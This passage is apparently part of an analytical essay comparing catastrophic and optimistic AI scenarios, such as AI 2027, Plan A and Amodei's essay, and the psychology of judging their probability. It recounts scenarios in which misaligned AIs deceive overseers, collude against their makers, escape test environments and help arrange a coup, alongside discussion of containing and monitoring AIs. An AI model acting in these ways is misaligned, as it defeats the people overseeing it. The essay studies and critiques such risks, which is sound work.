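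In one catastrophe scenario, using AI to pursue measurable goals works well at first, because the measures and the real aims mostly agree. As AI takes over more of the work of companies and governments, the measures and the aims diverge. Police receive fewer reports of crime, partly because people have stopped reporting it. Companies earn higher profits by manipulating customers and officials. People notice some of the problems and pass reforms, but they have to judge those reforms using more measurements, which AI systems also learn to satisfy. Eventually people understand too little of events to change their direction, and human wishes come to have little influence on the future.

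The story contains no vote that could have gone the other way and no attack to defend against. This makes a response harder to imagine, since the people affected get most of what they asked for at each step. But it also leaves more time to respond, and Christiano's sceptics can point out that societies have often replaced bad measures with better ones.

### Amodei's essay and the better ending of *AI 2027*

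Much of the later writing about a good future with AI draws on *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei asks what the world might look like if everything goes right. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies, and calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

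Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways of editing genes, have driven much of the progress in biology, and that talented researchers could make many more of them. He doesn't expect instant results, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time. Even so, he thinks AI could help people prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He extends the argument to mental illness and poverty, but is less confident about peace and democracy, because he sees no reason for AI to favour them.

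The essay is a story about what people could do with an AI they control. It doesn't cover how they came to control it, because Amodei deliberately sets the risks aside. In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the essay commendable but tease Amodei for trying to avoid sounding like science fiction while predicting a century of progress in a decade.

The better ending of *AI 2027* does explain how people keep control. It starts from the same leak and evidence, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link through which half a million copies of Agent-4 share memories, and outside experts question isolated copies about their research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

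Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, so researchers can read its plans. Safer-1 is also misaligned, and it speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By comparing its reasoning with the goals they intended, the researchers find a better way to train, and by January 2028 they have an aligned model. Meanwhile, the president makes five trailing companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain to protect its lead over China. A superintelligence, Safer-4, follows in April. By then the AIs have written most of the evidence for their own safety. The researchers haven't made a mistake, but they know they would discover one too late to fix it.

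The Chinese AI is still misaligned and secretly agrees to betray its makers in return for a share of the resources in space. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, fusion power and a basic income that ends poverty, but a tiny group of people controls the AIs and inequality rises steeply. Around 2030 the AIs help arrange a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly dominates. Many readers outside the United States would hesitate to call this flourishing.

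### Plan A

The most detailed optimistic scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group published in July 2026. Alexander, who did some of the writing, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027*. In the late 2020s the American president realises that the government cannot control AI while racing China, and proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

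The two countries first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit. This would account for an estimated 98.5% of the chips. Each country assumes that the other has hidden the rest, but they calculate that a secret project with so little computing power would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

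From the early 2030s the two governments let companies train better models, up to a ceiling they raise together. In the middle of the decade they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and put billions of copies to work, many of them on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Nobody has to trust these copies at first, because they run in guarded data centres whose connections are too slow for a model to escape, while other AIs and people watch what they do.

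The economy grows faster than any country's ever has. In their write-up of Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) mention growth of about 85% in 2032–33 and say that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone receives a dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure they have solved alignment, governments give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers. No one builds a superintelligence until after that.

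The authors argue against waiting longer because they expect the treaty to weaken with time, as arms control treaties have, and better technology to eventually make dangerous AI so cheap to build that it could not be policed. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers AI might have removed, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

The story depends on a stipulation that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would. They give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%, so on these figures the chance of following the plan and avoiding total catastrophe is about 4% to 17%.

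### Five jobs for a scenario

A scenario can prove that an outcome is possible, illustrate a general argument, forecast, test an intuition or motivate people to act. It can succeed at one of these and fail completely at another.

One coherent story is enough to show that an outcome is possible. Every step must be consistent with what people know, and the steps must lead to the outcome without assuming it, but the story as a whole can be unlikely. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as such a story when it calls the plan plausible enough to aim for. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the group had earlier tried to write an ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the politics realistic. Plan A now has such an ending, but only by stipulating that one of the two governments is wise.

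When a story illustrates a general argument, its details are meant to be replaceable. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable in this way. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten mentions their caveats that the story is only an example, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) states the claim it illustrates, that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI. Such a story should show readers how the parts of the argument fit together, and its conclusion should still hold when the details change. It fails if the conclusion depends on something the general argument doesn't supply. The Sable story may fail in this way because it relies on an overnight jump in ability. If Sable had improved slowly over several years, Galvanic would have had many chances to catch it scheming while it was still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show either that Galvanic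 would waste those chances or that some such jump is likely.

*AI 2027* attempts something harder, stating that its "goal is predictive accuracy". A forecast succeeds if its claims come true about as often as the forecaster said they would, so not every detail of a long story has to be right. Lifland says the team tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the particular goals of their misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

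Choosing the most likely event at each point would not have produced a likely story either. Lifland's example is a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A story based on the most likely outcome for each month would therefore be too calm, and Lifland suspects that theirs was.

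The fairest way to judge such a forecast is to score its claims separately. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Planners in other fields usually avoid relying on a single story. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts that scenario with the sets of pathways used in climate research, which cover several possible futures. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident.

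A scenario can also test an intuition, because changing one detail can show readers what their reaction depends on. *AI 2027* suits this well because the committee has the same evidence in both endings. Someone who thinks it was reckless to continue in the race ending should think so even if Agent-4 had turned out harmless. Someone who likes the better ending should ask whether they would still like it if China had won. The test fails if the reaction comes from something incidental, such as how horribly people die. *AI 2027* encourages a related use by offering prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and Lifland hopes readers will identify the point at which they stop believing the story.

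Finally, a story can motivate people to act. It succeeds if they take actions that are justified by reasons outside the story, and fails if they do nothing or act on a mistake. Amodei openly states this aim, arguing that people need hope as well as fear. So does the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group disclaimed any such aim for *AI 2027*, but Lifland says they also hoped that a story would feel more pressing than an abstract argument. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Whether that helped depends on how good the forecast was.

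Christiano also claims to describe what is likely, but gives no dates. Amodei's essay is partly a forecast, but it is conditional on avoiding disaster, so a disaster would not refute his view of what AI could do for medicine.

### The dilemma about detail

Anyone who warns about superintelligence without describing how it would kill people can expect the reply that they have shown no route to disaster, but if they do describe one, critics can say it is too specific to believe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) sympathises with both sides. Sceptics complain that the risks sound like "low-quality science fiction" and understandably ask for detailed, plausible scenarios. But he thinks there are three obstacles to providing them, which he calls "persuasion paradoxes".

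First, any route to extinction that a person can describe in detail is one that a person could discover, so it leaves out whatever only a superintelligence would notice. Second, a sufficiently strong argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, so the best warnings tend not to come true. Third, the most convincing evidence would be a working plan for killing everyone, which decent people are reluctant to develop or publish.

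Nielsen contrasts this with the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They could explain which materials would split and how a chain reaction would follow. He thinks it is reasonable to demand that sort of argument for catastrophic AI risk, but that the subject makes it unusually hard to give.

The first obstacle is the most important. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. People can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing how, but their confidence comes from thousands of earlier games. There is no similar record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Nielsen's point therefore explains why a detailed route to catastrophe may be missing even if the danger is real. It isn't evidence of the danger, because the route would also be missing in a safe world.

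Part of the dilemma disappears once we separate showing that a disaster is possible from showing that it is likely. Someone who asks for a possible route to disaster should accept a coherent one, even if it is improbable. The objection that a story is too specific applies to forecasts, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable. But the person who told the story can't then treat it as evidence that disaster is likely. To show that, they would need either many different routes to disaster, so that blocking one would make little difference, or a general argument that the details don't matter.

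Optimistic stories face a version of this dilemma too. If Amodei could describe a cure in detail, people might find it without a superintelligence, so optimists have to be vague. In both endings of *AI 2027*, new medicines simply arrive every week. When optimists do give details, the details attract the same disbelief. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the better ending, and Alexander himself calls the middle of Plan A a "pleasant fantasy".

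But nobody has to keep a cure secret for safety. Medicine also has a long record of success, so it's reasonable to expect clever researchers to find cures that nobody can yet describe. That record supports the claim that a controlled superintelligence would be very useful. It gives much less support to the claim that people will control one, and optimists need to offer a mechanism for that as much as pessimists need one for their own claims.

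### Buterin's objection from inside the story

Most critics of *AI 2027* objected to its dates. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, instead accepted the story's technology for the sake of argument and asked what else would be true in that world. Its people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so he questioned why a disease could still kill them so easily in 2030.

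Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and simple improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Constant genetic monitoring of the air would also make it hard for a new germ to reach everyone unnoticed. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with filters and sensors.

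These defences would not have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. But Buterin acknowledges that this depends on Consensus-1 not controlling everyone's physical security, not being able to hack all the defences at once, and not persuading people that they don't need any. He thinks the last two conditions are achievable. Developers with good AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it, and people could have their own AI advisers to help them resist manipulation.

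In response, Lifland conceded to AXRP that the bioweapon was just one mechanism, but he considers the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and people defer to them. The AIs could wait or choose another method if better air filters made an attack risky. In the race ending, the second-strongest AI is also misaligned and has made a deal with the strongest, so nobody has a powerful AI on their side.

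This is a good defence of the ending, but it means that the outcome depends very little on the bioweapon. It depends mainly on the earlier assumption that every powerful AI is misaligned and that people put such systems in charge of nearly everything, including their own protection. Buterin's critique is strongest against that assumption. If several groups had AIs they could trust, even slightly weaker ones, those AIs could run the defences he proposes. He therefore worries about plans to build one dominant AI and hope it is friendly, and he criticises the better ending for leaving humanity dependent on a single mind. He still wants to slow the development of superintelligence. Plan A is closer to his view than *AI 2027* was, since it spreads AI among many companies and countries.

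The same method can find weak points in an optimistic story. In Plan A, voters and politicians make unusually good decisions because they have excellent AI advisers. But for much of the 2030s, the plan's safety depends on confining and monitoring expert-level AIs that may be misaligned. If the advisers are among those AIs, possibly misaligned systems are shaping the policies meant to contain them. If the advisers are much weaker, it's less clear why they would transform politics. Plan A would need to explain how people could check the advice, for example by comparing rival systems or scoring past predictions.

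### The revised dates

The dates in *AI 2027* have caused more confusion than anything else in it. When it was published, its authors thought AI with human-level general ability was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but that it would probably arrive later. Both can be true because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The story originally matched Kokotajlo's median, but he had moved it later before publication, and changing the plot would have been a lot of work.

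In July 2025 they changed their forecasting model, which pushed its median for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. In November they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, since many readers had missed the footnote. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the story. In the Plan A scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a treaty, compared with December 2027 in *AI 2027*.

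A delay of two or three years counts against the original story as a forecast, though less than it would if 2027 had been the median forecast. The delay makes little difference to the argument that a company in a race might ignore ambiguous warnings. But it could change the ending, because Buterin's defences become more realistic with every extra year people have to build them.

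## How detail and vividness affect estimates of probability

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers often find a detailed story easier to believe than a bare claim. Calculating a consistent estimate shows how far people's own estimates depart from it.

### Steps and routes

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. If each step is only 50% likely, the probability falls to about 0.1%. For the story to have even odds, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

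An outcome that can happen in several independent ways is more likely than any one of them. If a catastrophe could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe. Someone who considered each way separately could correctly judge it very unlikely and still overlook the roughly one-in-four chance of catastrophe overall.

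This depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all ten require an AI that wants to get rid of people, they will tend to happen or fail together, and in the extreme case the total probability is only 3%. A list of ten weapons a superintelligence might use is therefore a reason to think an attack would succeed, but not that one would happen.

Optimistic stories have the same structure. Listing more diseases that a superintelligence could cure doesn't make it more likely that people will control one.

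### Too much detail and too many steps

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied what they called the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example is Linda, a philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount that 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

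Critics have suggested that respondents took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or took "probable" to mean something like "fits the description". Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids the first problem. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second scenario includes the first. Each participant saw only one version, so none could have read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion. The invasion gave the second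 group a reason for the break in relations that the first group apparently hadn't thought of.

Yudkowsky applied the result to futurists in an early blog post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, warning that added details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable. Sceptics now make a similar complaint about his own scenarios. He and Soares can answer that Sable is only an illustration, but readers would still be mistaking plausibility for probability if the story left them more worried than the general argument justified.

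Incentives and discussion can weaken the effect. When Charness and colleagues paid people a small amount for a correct answer to the Linda problem, significantly fewer got it wrong, and letting people discuss the problem in pairs or groups of three reduced errors further. Forecasters who take care and check one another's work are probably less vulnerable to the effect than someone reading a story alone.

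Splitting an event into steps can also make it look too improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. With even odds at each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%. He won the nomination the next year. One result can't prove that a forecast of 2% was wrong, but the method is weak because it keeps the odds at 50% throughout. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

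Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for underestimating an outcome's probability by dividing it into many steps and multiplying the estimates for each. People tend to estimate each step as though they knew nothing about the others, and many are reluctant to call any step 95% likely because that sounds overconfident. If the true figure is 95% at each of ten steps, the conclusion is 60% likely, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time will end up at 11%. The outcome may also be possible without some of the steps.

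A critic can arrive at a very low probability for MIRI's conclusion by dividing the argument into enough steps. Ten steps at 70% each, for example, multiply to less than 3%. A supporter who tells the same argument as a single story can come away thinking it is likely. Anyone who estimates the conclusion directly and then step by step will probably get two different answers, and should work out which steps account for the difference.

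### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the question by how humanity might survive. They start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AIs govern but leave people largely free to run their own lives. They consider the next few thousand years, a much longer period than most forecasts cover.

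If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The first could be false because scientific barriers stop progress (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). The second could be false because the AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that is planning to do so (oversight).

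Cappelen and colleagues find a serious problem with each story. A technical plateau would have to last despite all the money and talent going into AI. It would also have to stop progress early, since millions of AIs at merely human level might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons systems. A cultural plateau would require rivals in a race to agree on a ban and keep it for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could help bring this about, as the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, but they know of no accident that has restrained a technology for nearly that long.

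Alignment requires only that AIs have no reason to destroy people, but AIs may compete with people for resources and may resist being controlled. Harmless indifference might not last either, because if the first superintelligences left for space, companies would build others that stayed to be useful. Small risks in oversight also accumulate. A system of controls with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year has a 63% chance of failing at some point in a thousand years.

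The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. They estimate the chance that the first fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and continue in the same way. Their examples give very different totals:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
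| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle four columns show the chance that each layer saves humanity if the previous ones have failed. Changing the chance of failure at every layer from 50% to 90% raises the chance of destruction from about 6% to 66%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The authors mistakenly say this about the chance of survival, where the two differ only by a factor of about three.)

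They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail, just to keep the estimate no higher than 5%.

This is a useful way to make an optimist's assumptions explicit, but the total depends on how the authors drew up the list. They treat a standoff among rival AIs as a special case of oversight. If it were a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 3.1%, and a sixth such layer, perhaps Buterin's physical defences, would bring it down to 1.6%. Merging the two plateaus into one layer at 50% would raise the original figure to 12.5%. The estimate can therefore vary by a factor of eight with no new evidence about AI. The authors acknowledge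 that readers could add "other survival stories" and doubt that this would vindicate the strong optimist. But it could take the moderate optimist's estimate below 5%, and the 5% figure is their main conclusion.

People are also likely to underestimate how closely the layers are connected. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI is an easy problem, in which case each layer works 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is a hard one, in which case each works 10% of the time. This person would give any single layer a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying four of those gives a 6.25% chance that all four layers fail, but the correct answer is about 33%, because failure at the first layer is strong evidence that the problem is hard. If the first layer fails, the second has only an 18% chance of working. The authors ask for conditional probabilities of this kind, but a reader who fills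 in the table quickly will probably not supply them.

Most of the disagreement is about the estimate for alignment. That story includes every case in which a powerful AI has no reason to destroy people, whether or not anyone worked to make it so. Someone who thinks such systems would usually be harmless can give it a probability of 95%, and someone who agrees with MIRI can give it 2%. The table shows what follows from each number, but people still have to argue over which one is right.

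Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who are sceptical of the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. They think stories of destruction stop seeming speculative once one notices that stories of survival are speculative too. This is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes survival. But a sceptic could ask for the probability of each story of destruction instead, and the same person might well give a lower total probability of destruction than when asked about stories of survival, an effect psychologists have studied.

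### What imagining an event does to its probability

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. This was the first of two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic), and that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily.

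Small probabilities also seem larger when examples are easy to imagine. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence but who claimed the match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when it was easy to imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Estimates of AI risk are often in the range where this effect could matter most, because readers have little feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 1% and may rely on a story to choose between them.

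In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, called support theory, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. They asked one group of Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the answers averaged 58%. Other students estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Breaking the category into parts reminded people of causes they would otherwise have neglected.

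The larger figure was more accurate, because more than 90% of American deaths are from natural causes. Unpacking an event into specific cases raises the estimate whether the original was too high or too low, so if a list of AI disasters makes someone more worried, that doesn't show they are now too worried.

Later work supports only part of the theory. Separate estimates of the parts tend to add up to more than an estimate of the whole. Tversky and Koehler also predicted that people would give a higher estimate if a single question mentioned some of the parts, but Steven Sloman and colleagues did not find this in 2004. Mentioning typical examples had no effect, while mentioning unusual ones lowered the estimates, apparently because people then thought mainly about those. Illustrating AI risk with swarms of tiny robots might therefore leave an audience less worried than giving no example.

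Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested whether scenarios would improve them (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). In one exercise, forecasters considered several possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. They gave each future a higher probability as they worked through it in more detail, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the forecasters Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had been more accurate than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with a single idea. Foxes' forecasts got worse in the exercise, and they found it easier than hedgehogs did to imagine how each future might come about.

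This is worrying for AI forecasting, where people often prepare estimates by writing scenarios and take pride in being open-minded. A simple partial remedy is to make forecasters list all the outcomes, including the dull ones, and adjust their numbers until they add up to 100%. A person who gives 30% to an AI takeover, 30% to a dictatorship armed with AI, 40% to shared abundance and 40% to slow, ordinary progress has to cut 40 percentage points from the total.

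### Which arguments about AI persuade people

Few experiments have tested these effects on AI risk itself. The most informative about arguments is a set of informal polls that AI Impacts ran on about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the ten real arguments. One, for example, is that AIs could pursue goals that people fail to make compatible with human welfare, and so come to control the future. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

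AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the arguments had very little effect. In the main poll, 65% of people didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument about music did poorly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, so their ratings can't have depended much on whether an argument supported its conclusion.

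The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AIs as a rival species or as competent agents with bad goals ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last. One reader suggested that this last argument may have reassured people because it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%.

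The way AI Impacts asked the question also affected the answers. People gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included options for less than 1% and for 1–5%, than when they typed a number or moved a slider. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on the whole. The samples were small and AI Impacts didn't check carefully for errors, but the polls suggest that many members of the public don't have a settled estimate for an argument to change.

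A live event moved people's estimates further. After Soares spoke at Harvard about AI and extinction, the average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have learned the most or been the easiest to sway, but the study had no control group, so its results can't show which. Soares was also one of the study's two authors.

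*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reading can change opinions. The researchers gave 815 Americans articles about AI and compared their answers before and after. Most participants read articles with a neutral tone, some of which described AI in human terms, for instance by mentioning how models "think". The human terms made little or no difference. But 97 participants read excerpts from published articles warning of catastrophic risks and major harms, and their views shifted substantially. Lively wording alone apparently isn't enough to change opinions, although the study can't show whether the warnings worked because of their evidence or because they were frightening.

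Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories of extinction make people neglect the harms AI is already doing, as some critics worry. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, who saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. One experiment gave weak evidence that they made immediate harms seem less serious, but the next, larger one did not. In all groups of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

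That result is a fairly good answer to the critics for a single reading of headlines. Stories of extinction may still be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that talking directly about the most severe risks is unlikely to build the public movement its authors want.

### Comparing catastrophic and optimistic stories

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a detailed story of AI catastrophe with an equally detailed story of AI abundance and measured how each affected people's probability estimates. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about AI's benefits, but these were not detailed stories, and the article reports no effect for that group. Hou and colleagues did not test optimistic articles. Other researchers have compared favourable and unfavourable news articles about AI and found that the unfavourable ones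 changed opinions more, but those articles covered topics such as jobs, health care and surveillance.

The closest comparison comes from the message-testing firm Engagious, whose *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that heard one script calling for safety rules and another making the optimistic case for AI. In July, the first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced these with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to both groups. They didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about health, food and economic growth.

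The firm gives no sample sizes, and it was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, so it had little reason to make the opposing script equally good. Still, the groups' reaction to the escape wasn't necessarily biased. A model breaking out of a test environment is evidence that developers can fail to contain their systems, but it is much weaker evidence that such a failure would kill everyone, and a frightened listener may not separate the two. A fair comparison would have given the optimists a true story as well, perhaps about a patient cured by an AI-discovered drug.

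Making a future feel close doesn't always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write stories, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the problem feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment measured probability estimates. In a March 2024 survey, political scientists told Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people given the near dates were not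 significantly more alarmed.

### Which way the bias runs

Pinker thinks that vividness makes people overestimate the chance of doom. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, so a disaster from science fiction can worry them as much as a real danger. He adds that the more ways people can imagine things going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will. He blames the availability heuristic, a general bias towards bad news, and the respect that commentators earn by sounding grave. His example is the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail at the start of 2000, which turned out to be mostly unfounded.

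Much of the psychology supports him, but some of what he describes is sound reasoning. If the new ways for things to go wrong are real and independent, the total risk is higher than people had thought. Imagining good outcomes also makes them seem more likely. Carroll's students imagined a candidate winning, which many of them would have welcomed. Someone who pictures a world without cancer may likewise come to think it more likely, especially if they want it.

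People may also underrate outcomes that are hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague disorientation. Students who tried to imagine catching the disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to get it than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to get it, apparently because they took the difficulty of imagining the disease as evidence that they wouldn't catch it.

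Some catastrophic AI outcomes are easier to imagine than others. Films have made killer robots very easy to imagine, as the pandemic has engineered viruses. The gradual loss of control that Christiano describes is much harder to picture. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. People may therefore assign too much of their total probability of catastrophe to sudden takeovers and too little to slow ones. The same could be true of benefits, since a cure for cancer is easier to picture than a long run of small improvements to government or farming that might do as much good.

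Pinker has given a good reason to distrust many estimates of extinction risk, including some that are too low. To show that these estimates should be lower, he would need evidence that the people making them have been swayed more by vivid disasters than by the difficulty of imagining unfamiliar ones. The experiments don't settle this, partly because most of their participants were students or members of the public who had never tried to estimate the risk. A forecaster who has thought about AI for ten years has imagined many disasters, but has also had time to hear the objections to them.

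## Who has to argue for what: extraordinary claims, analogies and testability

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk also argue that a prediction of human extinction is the more surprising claim, that the people who make it therefore have to supply the evidence, and that they have supplied very little. This argument doesn't depend on how vividly anyone imagines a disaster. It is about what to believe, and it doesn't settle what developers should be allowed to build.

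### Extraordinary claims

The argument has three premises: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, extinction by AI is an extraordinary claim, and the evidence for it is thin. Anyone who accepts all three should give extinction a low probability until better evidence appears.

The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound if "extraordinary" means improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, because it then just puts the odds formula into words. But people also call a claim extraordinary when it is momentous, and a momentous claim can be quite probable. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour will kill him within a year is making a momentous claim, but an ordinary scan may be enough to justify it. Extinction would be momentous too, but we can't infer from that how likely it is.

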